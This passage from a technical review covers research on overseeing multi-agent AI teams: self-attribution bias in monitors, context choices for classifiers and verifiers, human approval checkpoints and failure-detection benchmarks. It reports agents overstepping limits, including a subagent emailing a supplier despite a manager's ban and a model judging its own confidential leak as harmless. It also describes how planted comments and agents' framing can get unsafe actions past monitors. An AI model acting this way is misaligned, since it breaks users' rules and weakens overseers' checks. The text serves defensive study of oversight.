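Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, isolated one effect of a shared conversation. A chat model's context consists of turns. User turns contain what the model receives, and assistant turns contain what it has written. The researchers had models rate the same action in different positions:

- In a fresh context, the action appears in a user turn of a new conversation.
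- In the previous-turn format, the action appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it within one response.

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on code changes and on computer tasks such as handling email. They use the term self-attribution bias for a model rating actions more favourably when they appear in its own turns. Each model showed this bias in at least some of the tests.

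One test used GPT-5's patches (code changes) for real software bugs, with the projects' own tests establishing which patches worked. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with a score called AUROC. Ignoring ties, this is

AUROC = P(a random working patch gets a higher rating than a random faulty one)

A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the score was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. GPT-5 therefore put about 1% of pairs in the wrong order in a fresh context, 8% in the previous-turn format and 11% in the same-turn format.

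GPT-5 raised its ratings of faulty patches more than those of working ones, so a stricter threshold would reject more working patches along with the faulty ones. If it had added one point to every rating, the order would have stayed the same and a stricter threshold would have corrected the problem.

In another test, researchers planted comments in software projects that told the model to write insecure code, and kept only the patches that obeyed them. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the monitor's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of sending a confidential document to an outsider at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had just taken that action. Large changes in the opposite direction, towards greater caution, were five to ten times rarer.

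Telling the monitor who wrote the patch had little effect. In a fresh context, average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt attributed the patch to the monitor, to another model or to nobody. Removing the agents' names from a transcript is therefore unlikely to help if the action stays in an assistant turn. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget didn't consistently reduce the bias either.

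Standard tests can hide this weakness. Developers often evaluate a monitor on a fixed set of recorded actions, many produced by other models or by people. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the self-attributed formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who relied on such a test would expect nearly perfect separation and might deploy a monitor that does much worse when it reviews its own actions. To measure the bias, the developer has to let the monitor generate actions and then rate them in the format the deployed system will use.

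The experiments used short, simple tasks and models from 2025 or earlier. They didn't cover long runs, compaction or teams. In many teams, the orchestrator receives a subagent's work as the result of a tool call, so the bias may be weaker than when an agent reviews its own turn. The risk is clearest when the software prompts the subagent with "Was that email safe?" in the conversation where it wrote the email. This design is tempting because it is easy to build and can save money by reusing text the model has already processed. Copying the record into a new context costs more, but the email then no longer appears as the model's own turn.

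### Fresh sessions and their corrected results

Reviewing work in a fresh session removes the whole production history from the reviewer's context. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 samples of Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Each sample contained five planted errors, and the same model reviewed the samples with different amounts of context.

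Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that it finds. F1 combines precision P and recall R, and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows averages over the individual reviews, so the F1 column doesn't exactly follow from the other two.

| Review | What the reviewer received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
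|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review, same session | The full conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). It beat a single same-session review by only 1.5 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.26). Its lead over a fresh reviewer given the request narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

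The first version of the paper reported a significant advantage for the fresh session over all three alternatives, based on the first of three runs. Song later checked the records and found that one same-session run was unreliable, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The corrected version excludes that run. It also shows that the fresh session ranked first only in the first run, with an F1 of 37.2%, and scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two.

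A program matched the reviewers' findings to planted errors and counted real but unplanted defects as false alarms, so the low scores don't mean that most of the findings were wrong. The program also relied partly on Korean keywords, although many of the fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so the scores could understate how well those reviews did.

These results support starting a new session for a second review, but only weakly support replacing a single same-session review. They also provide little evidence about lost constraints, because the planted errors were defects in the work itself, such as wrong facts and contradictions.

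### Adding a different model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models review the same 30 pieces of work. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a significant difference (p = 0.006).

The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, rather than from using different models. On the 29 pieces of work with complete records, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that wasn't significant. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower F1 than Claude's fresh reviews, so choosing a different model isn't enough if that model is weak. The headline figures also come from favourable runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0%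 to 42.7%.

The different models did find partly different errors. Pairs of reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their correct findings, while Claude shared 46% with GPT-5.4 and 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models' misses still overlapped. In the headline comparison, Claude found 56 errors by itself and GPT-5.4 found 64. If each error had been equally easy to find and the two models had missed errors independently, the expected share found by at least one would have been

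56/150 + 64/150 − (56/150 × 64/150) ≈ 64%

That would be about 96 errors, 11 more than the pair actually found.

A much larger comparison also shows that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company. It was also greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

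The researchers then used one model's answers to grade another's. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overestimated weaker models. The overestimate was often larger for models from the same company as the grader. The grader also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

Multiple-choice questions are a long way from decisions about permission, but the overlap matters whenever a team relies on several monitors. If two verifiers each approve a bad action with probability a, and their verdicts have correlation ρ, then

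P(both approve) = a² + ρ × a(1 − a)

If each verifier approves a bad action 20% of the time (a = 0.2), two independent verifiers both approve it 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, they both approve it 12% of the time. The earlier calculation for three verifiers assumed independence, so it is too optimistic for models that tend to fail on the same cases. A developer can estimate ρ by running the verifiers on the same labelled actions and comparing their misses.

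### What auto mode gains by hiding text

Auto mode's classifier normally receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the set of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the shorter transcript is easier to read and that the agent's framing is less likely to influence the verdict. For example, an agent might write that the user had "implicitly approved" an action earlier.

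When the classifier saw only tool calls, it had the lowest false-negative rate of the three versions. But without the user's messages, it blocked actions that the user had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no error rates for either alternative, so the size of these differences is unknown.

Auto mode also withholds tool results from its classifier because they can contain planted instructions. The classifier can often judge an action without them. For example, if the agent tries to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the command itself is enough to justify a block, whatever the agent read beforehand.

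The omission matters more when a command's meaning depends on an earlier result, as it did for "job abc123", an ID whose origin the classifier couldn't establish. The supplier email has a similar problem if it goes to an unfamiliar address, because the company's records may be the only place that links that address to a supplier. One possible compromise is for ordinary software to look up who owns the job or address and give the classifier only that fact, so that it doesn't have to read the rest of the tool result.

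### What judges lose without the execution record

Hiding the agent's actions is riskier than hiding its arguments. In *MAS-Loop* (Lin, Yang and Qin, 2026), a model produced 16 team designs for each question, and a judge chose which team's answer to use. Some judges saw only the question and the designs, which list the agents' roles, tools and connections. Others also saw records of what the agents had done. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct on two sets of research questions. MAS-JudgeRM is a small model trained for this task.

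| Judge | Questions | Design only | Design and execution record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | HotpotQA | 51.5% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | BrowseComp-Plus | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| MAS-JudgeRM | HotpotQA | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| MAS-JudgeRM | BrowseComp-Plus | 11.3% | 22.6% |

Without the records, the DeepSeek judge scored slightly below the 53.0% achieved on HotpotQA with no selection. The records helped both judges but required about four times as many tokens. Even with them, the judges fell short of a perfect judge, which would have reached 77.0% on HotpotQA and 26.8% on BrowseComp-Plus with the same candidates. In *MAS-ProVe*, by contrast, the judge scored highest on average when it read only the current step.

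Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested the effect of hidden execution more directly. They gave seven models the same recorded runs in different forms and counted how many correct verdicts the models lost when some of the evidence disappeared. The runs came from four benchmarks, and the models used four methods of checking. The researchers hid the evidence in three ways:

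| What the verifier no longer saw | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Individual steps inside a combined action | 31.0% |
| The work behind a delegation, leaving the instruction and the returned result | 30.9% |
| Earlier history, replaced by a marker | 20.3% |

The second row resembles the supplier case. A verifier given only "get delivery data" and three figures has no evidence of the email, even if it is also told of the manager's ban.

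Verifiers could lose a correct verdict by giving a wrong one or by giving none. When combined actions hid the steps, verifiers that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of the cases they had previously judged correctly, and no usable verdict in 0.7%. Verifiers that first had to assess whether the evidence was sufficient gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and none in 24.0%. This second method loses more verdicts, but it may be safer if the software fetches the full record whenever a verdict is missing. Verifiers that could request more of the record still lost 23.6% of their correct verdicts when delegations hid the steps.

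Restoring the hidden evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but introduced errors in 5.2% of those that had remained correct. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, asking again with the same evidence recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts, restoring only the order and names of the tools recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%. In the supplier case, the tool names would show that the subagent had sent an email, but not whether it went to a supplier or a colleague.

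The recovery from asking again suggests that some verdicts were unstable. Others may have been right by chance from the start, since the models scored only 51% to 66% on one benchmark even with the full record. Missing evidence therefore probably doesn't explain all of the 30.9%, although the much better results from exact restoration show that it explains a large part.

The execution record can also mislead a verifier that never checks what changed. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested runs in which an agent tried to save a change but the change didn't take effect. Its verifier compared the record with the final state and scored 1.00 at separating these runs from correct ones. Two verifiers that had the record but didn't make this comparison scored −0.10 and −0.20, meaning they flagged correct runs more often than faulty ones.

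### Choosing what to show each monitor

Developers can give a step too little context or too much. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a coding workflow whose checking step needed details of the repair but ran in an isolated context that didn't include them. In another workflow, a model judged several answer options in one conversation, so its earlier verdicts could influence later ones, even though the judgements were supposed to be independent.

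*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a separate verifier for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The verifier shares no reasoning or prompts with the acting agent. It uses fresh screenshots to check whether the requested change took place and whether protected information stayed the same. A supplier team could similarly have its verifier examine the company's outgoing mail as well as the finished table.

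The information the verifier sees also limits how useful its feedback can be. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents repaired a third to a half of their missed requirements when told only that verification had failed. The paper recommends showing the verifier more instead of adding more attempts, and sending its verdict directly to the subagents.

The table applies these findings to the main kinds of monitor. The evidence comes from different tasks, so a developer should test each choice on the team's own runs.

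| Monitor | What it should see | How to handle the agents' own words | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before a tool call | The user's messages, the full call, and verified facts about any unfamiliar ID or recipient | Leave out their reasons, and label the orchestrator's instruction as an agent's choice | Permission comes from the user, and a persuasive argument can distort the verdict |
| Check at delegation | The user's full request and the exact instruction to the subagent | Treat the instruction as the thing to judge | A missing constraint becomes visible only when the monitor compares the two |
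| Check when a subagent returns | The user's full request, all tool calls and their results | Compare the subagent's report with the record | A correct report can omit a forbidden action |
| Supervisor that gives advice | The user's request, the current plan, and recent actions and results | Read their reasons to find the misunderstanding, but never as permission | Useful advice has to address what the agent got wrong |
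| Monitor of written reasoning | The agent's reasoning alongside its actions | Use it to raise alarms, but not to approve actions | Reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action, but it can also be incomplete |
| Verifier of finished work | The user's request, the result, the execution record and the actual final state | Withhold claims of success and earlier verdicts | The verifier needs evidence of what happened without inheriting the team's conclusion |

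## Checkpoints with human review

At a human checkpoint, the team waits for a person to decide whether it may go ahead or whether its work is good enough. If the agents and their monitors all misread the manager's request in the same way, the manager can still correct them. Unlike the monitors, the manager also has the authority to change the request, for example by allowing one email to the third supplier.

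| Checkpoint | What the person usually sees | What they can still prevent or undo |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The proposed steps | Everything, because no agent has acted yet |
| Approving an action | The next command or message | That action, but not earlier ones |
| Reviewing a handoff or milestone | An instruction to a subagent, or a finished part of the work | Before delegation, all the subagent's work; afterwards, only its reversible effects |
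| Answering an escalation | A question from an agent, or a step that a monitor has blocked | The pending step |
| Accepting the result | The finished work, sometimes with a log | Errors in the work itself, but not messages already sent |

In the supplier run, the manager would have had no reason to reject the two-stage plan. The handoff was the first point at which a person could have noticed that the ban was missing, by comparing "get delivery data" with the original request. The last chance to stop the email was an approval prompt just before it went out.

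*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agent systems asked the user to confirm only the final result. This interrupts users least, but they can't stop an email that the agent has already sent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends choosing the checkpoint according to the harm an action could cause, with logging for low-risk browsing and a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions.

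*Magentic-UI* describes a simple way to decide which actions need the user's approval. The developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Scrolling a page never needs approval and uploading a file always does. For an action in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask the user. In a 12-person study of the system, participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

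### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how well people review commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

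The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts carefully because there are so many. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. They also stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who reviewed only the classifier's doubtful cases might do better.

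The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage. The decline comes from comparing different people at different points in their sessions, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so neither rate predicts how often people or the classifier would stop a harmless-looking action such as the supplier email.

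Real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have had different tasks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

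### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because people also approve out of habit or to keep work moving.

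Most commands are probably safe, so even a perfect reviewer might approve 97% of them. Still, judging from these figures and the experiment, asking people about every command is probably a poor use of their attention. Reviewing plans is a better use of it, because users see fewer plans than commands, plans describe the work in ordinary language, and changes are easy to make at that stage.

However, the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect drift. Nobody planted errors in those plans, and a user may reject a plan because they prefer another method or have thought of something to add. Participants in the *Magentic-UI* study usually edited plans to include their own preferences. An agent can also drift after the user has approved a good plan.

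*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much the user took part in each stage. Participants could correct faulty plans and mistakes during execution, which improved the results, but on some tasks their edits made the plan worse. Taking part also required more mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, without helping them judge when to trust the agent. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled participants.

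People may also rely on the plan after the work is finished. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers put a lot of effort into planning but rarely watched an agent work. When they reviewed the result, several treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. A manager who did this in the supplier run would conclude that the team had only collected figures and built a table.

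*Magentic-UI* tests how much a user's help could improve results, with a language model playing the user. GPT-4o agents answered 30.3% of 162 GAIA questions correctly on their own, and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. The agents asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks. However, the simulated user also commented on the plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the gain shows the value of good information more than the value of human review.

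### Approving actions the user didn't request

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested action approval with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, including email, an airport trip and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

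| Who decides | People | Average prompts | Average time | Extra actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| A model chooses which actions to refer to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

In the second condition, the model referred all seven extra actions to the user, but people approved them 46.1% of the time. A monitor can therefore correctly refer an action to the user without preventing it. In the third condition, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions during the run, and they approved 66.8% of the extra actions they were asked about. Assignment wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited more people for this condition alone.

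The action most similar to the supplier email was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 109 people asked to approve it, 98 did. Approving it wasn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody had forbidden the call and users are entitled to accept extra help. In the supplier case, the manager had ruled out contact, so the approval prompt should show that ban next to the email. Otherwise the manager might approve the email because it looks helpful, without noticing that it breaks their rule.

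### Finding errors in finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

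In the second study, people recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed too, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The supplier run could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

The final study tested an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly, compared with 72.9% using the standard interface, and took 221 seconds per answer instead of 233. But judging from the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the standard one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest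 that the green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed to this false confidence.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence in 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the basic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed 10 of 36 such defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second, after seeing their earlier results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

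Most of them checked the code, but often in ways that couldn't expose the defect. One program ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Running the supplied example again didn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Participants ran a check that could reveal the defect in only 35 of the 71 cases, and in five of those they misread the result. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

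People were more careful after an obvious failure, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had correctly completed another task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people. If the effect is real, people reviewing a team that usually works well will have little reason to stay alert.

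### What a reviewer of a team needs to see

A single approval prompt may not show why an action is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only" from some supplier invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to realise that it shouldn't be sent.

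The researchers tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every participant reviewed six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
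| The same facts, with a statement connecting the earlier steps to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Connecting the facts for them may also have helped, but the difference between the last two screens was small enough to be due to chance. Connecting the facts made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than someone reviewing ordinary work.

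The better screens also took about twice as long to use as the short description. At 33 seconds per decision, the 720 requests in OpenAI's Auto-review snapshot would take a person more than six and a half hours. Detailed review is therefore practical only for a small share of a team's actions.

None of these experiments had people review a chain of handoffs, but they suggest what such a reviewer would need. The screen should show the manager's request word for word and any changes the manager has made since. It should place each handoff beside that request so the reviewer can see which limits the orchestrator left out and which permissions it added. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study asked for a similar comparison between the old and new versions of a plan when it changed.

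Before an irreversible action, the screen should show exactly what will happen and who it will affect. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts also show whether the user could reverse the action. For the supplier email, the manager would need to see the recipient, the text, the original ban and a warning that nobody can recall the message. Software should take these details from the pending tool call and the manager's own messages, not from an agent's description.

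The reviewer also needs a way to inspect the evidence behind any summary. Hossain and colleagues gave their participants correct statements about the earlier steps, but the monitor that would write those statements in practice detected only 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A confidently worded summary that omits a violation could make the reviewer less careful.

Agents don't reliably request a review. Magentic-UI's orchestrator asks the user for help when the task is unclear or the other agents get stuck, but the supplier subagent wasn't stuck, because it had an email tool. A fixed rule that pauses every message to an outsider would work better here. The approval request could offer the manager more than yes or no, as several Magentic-UI users requested. The manager could allow the email, leave the third figure blank or use an older one. Meanwhile, the team could continue with the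 other two suppliers.

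## Detection accuracy and the cost of false alarms

Every alarm interrupts an agent or takes up a person's time, so a monitor has to recognise acceptable work as well as bad work. Researchers usually test detectors on recorded runs with known faults and score up to four judgements. The supplier run shows why these can be hard to label.

| Judgement | In the supplier run |
|---|---|
| Did the run fail? | The table is correct, but the team broke the ban |
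| Which agent was responsible? | The subagent sent the email, but the orchestrator left out the ban |
| Which step was decisive? | The handoff or the email |
| What kind of error was it? | A disobeyed instruction or withheld information |

If the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction could have saved the run, it is probably the handoff. But picking the email is also a reasonable diagnosis, and a detector that does so gets no credit if the answer key contains only the handoff. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore combines several perspectives on each failure and grades the detector's explanation and proposed correction as well.

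### Locating the error in a finished run

The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In its first results, the best score was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the decisive step. The models judged only finished runs that had failed, so these scores don't measure false alarms on successful runs.

Newer models do better but still miss about half of the decisive steps. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 126 of the runs, again after they had finished. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the decisive step in 45.2% of these runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests. Random guessing scored 11.9%. Some of the improvement since 2025 may come from the choice of runs, because *CatchBench* left out 58 hand-crafted runs that differ in format and typical length.

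Many wrong answers are close to the right step. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a method that checks a record step by step scores 22.3% to 27.2% for naming the exact step and about 60% for naming one within three steps of it. The second score is less impressive for short runs, because a window of three steps on either side can cover seven of the steps in an eight-step run.

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) checks for each type of error before identifying the agents responsible. It turns each of 14 error types into a statement, such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements in the trajectory." A model reads the whole finished run and decides whether it supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it uncertain. If the run supports the statement, the model then names the responsible agents. This order should suit delegation failures, which may be visible only when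 the model compares several agents' messages.

The table gives micro-F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision and recall after pooling the labels from all runs. Each cell shows the score without VerifyMAS, then with it. The Qwen rows compare two ways of training the same model.

| Model | Benchmark | Agent | Error type | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Aegis-Bench | 37.48 → 49.52 | 20.65 → 27.95 | 7.44 → 7.59 |
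| GPT-4.1 | Who&When | 42.29 → 42.93 | 7.00 → 13.06 | 3.36 → 5.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Aegis-Bench | 41.32 → 53.61 | 19.93 → 27.27 | 6.96 → 7.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Who&When | 53.11 → 49.10 | 11.07 → 12.94 | 6.81 → 7.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Aegis-Bench | 60.03 → 61.86 | 19.61 → 29.95 | 5.05 → 11.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Who&When | 43.51 → 42.00 | 6.77 → 14.85 | 1.26 → 5.25 |

VerifyMAS mainly helps models recognise the type of error, and matching the error to the right agent remains very difficult. If GPT-4.1's precision and recall on Aegis-Bench were equal, only about one in 13 of its agent–error pairs would be right. The models tested are old by late 2026 standards, and the test doesn't score whether they identify the decisive step.

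### Planted errors

Labelling failures by hand is slow, so some newer benchmarks use planted errors. *Who&When Pro* (2026) presents 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the *Who&When Pro* researchers kept only errors that turned a success into a failure, and labelled each with an agent, a step and one of 18 error types.

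Planting errors makes the decisive step much less ambiguous, but planted errors can be easier to recognise than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that could help a detector score well without diagnosing the failure. It also found that on AFTraj, the dataset for the trained monitor AgentForesight, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1. The classifier did better on planted errors and worse on natural ones, so a different mix would have changed the ranking. Such a classifier can't check an email against a ban from several turns earlier, so a good score on planted errors is weak evidence that a detector would notice drift.

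The same audit criticises Aegis-Bench's scoring as too lenient, so the VerifyMAS scores on that benchmark may be flattering.

### Raising the alarm during the run

A monitor that has to decide during a run can't use the later steps or the run's final outcome. AgentForesight works under this restriction and has a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4.1.

AgentForesight's alarms often came slightly late. It flagged 125 of the 163 failed runs in the test, raising 50 alarms at the decisive step, 44 one turn later, 28 later still and three too early. It raised an alarm by the decisive step in only about a third of the failed runs. Even an alarm at that step comes after the faulty turn, so it could be too late to stop an email from being sent.

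Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the alarms helped teams recover. They returned each failed run to the step the monitor had flagged, gave the agent the monitor's diagnosis and let the team continue. The teams then succeeded in 107 of the 163 runs with AgentForesight, 98 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 72 with GPT-4.1. But the researchers didn't test how many teams would have succeeded by simply trying again, or how many good runs false alarms would have spoiled.

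AgentForesight's lead on Who&When may also depend on which runs were scored. Its published step accuracy is 57.69%, compared with 38.10% for GPT-4.1. These percentages correspond to 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 42, which suggests that each model was scored only on the runs where it raised an alarm. If so, GPT-4.1 located the decisive step in one more run than AgentForesight did.

Predicting failure early may not require much understanding of the run. In *CatchBench*, Zhao and colleagues used the first quarter of each recorded coding run to predict whether the run would fail. A model that used only the run's size and event counts had an AUROC of 0.794, where 0.5 is chance. Adding information about how the steps depended on each other raised the score by only 0.005, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Failed runs in this collection tended to be shorter, so length alone was a useful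 clue. On customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70 even with the whole record.

### Errors in successful runs

These benchmarks mostly classify runs by their final result, but a successful run can contain errors too. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) studied local errors that don't decide the result by themselves, which they call implicit failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro read 1,828 finished team runs and found at least one such error in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones.

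The 54.3% mostly reflects errors other than drift, such as failed tool calls (24.5%) and unsuitable actions (23.0%). Misunderstandings of the task, an agent's role or its constraints, which come closest to drift, made up only 2.8%. The labels are also incomplete, since two people who checked 45 of the runs found 21 errors that Gemini had missed.

Still, a success rate doesn't count the errors made in successful runs, where 51 of the 225 errors went unrepaired and affected a later step. The supplier run would also count as a success if judged only by its table. A team can also fail without drifting, for example because the figures it needs don't exist. A monitor could therefore raise the success rate without reducing drift, or reduce drift and leave more tables incomplete.

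Whether a run succeeds also depends partly on chance. Huang and colleagues restarted runs from the point of an error, once with the original step and once with a correction. When they kept the original step, the Magentic-One team repeated only 36.7% of its earlier successes on GAIA. To measure drift, researchers would need to compare the actions in both successful and failed runs with what the user asked for.

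### One bad action in 1,000

A detector's error rates don't by themselves determine how often its alarms are right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of actions that are bad. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions and missed 17% of overeager ones. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is bad. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are then bad and 99,900 are acceptable:

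bad actions caught = 100 × 0.83 = 83

bad actions missed = 100 × 0.17 = 17

acceptable actions blocked = 99,900 × 0.004 ≈ 400

The classifier raises about 483 alarms and 83 of them are right, or about one in six. In general, if π is the base rate, s the share of bad actions caught and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

The table shows what happens when only the base rate changes.

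| Bad actions | Caught per 100,000 actions | Acceptable actions blocked | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

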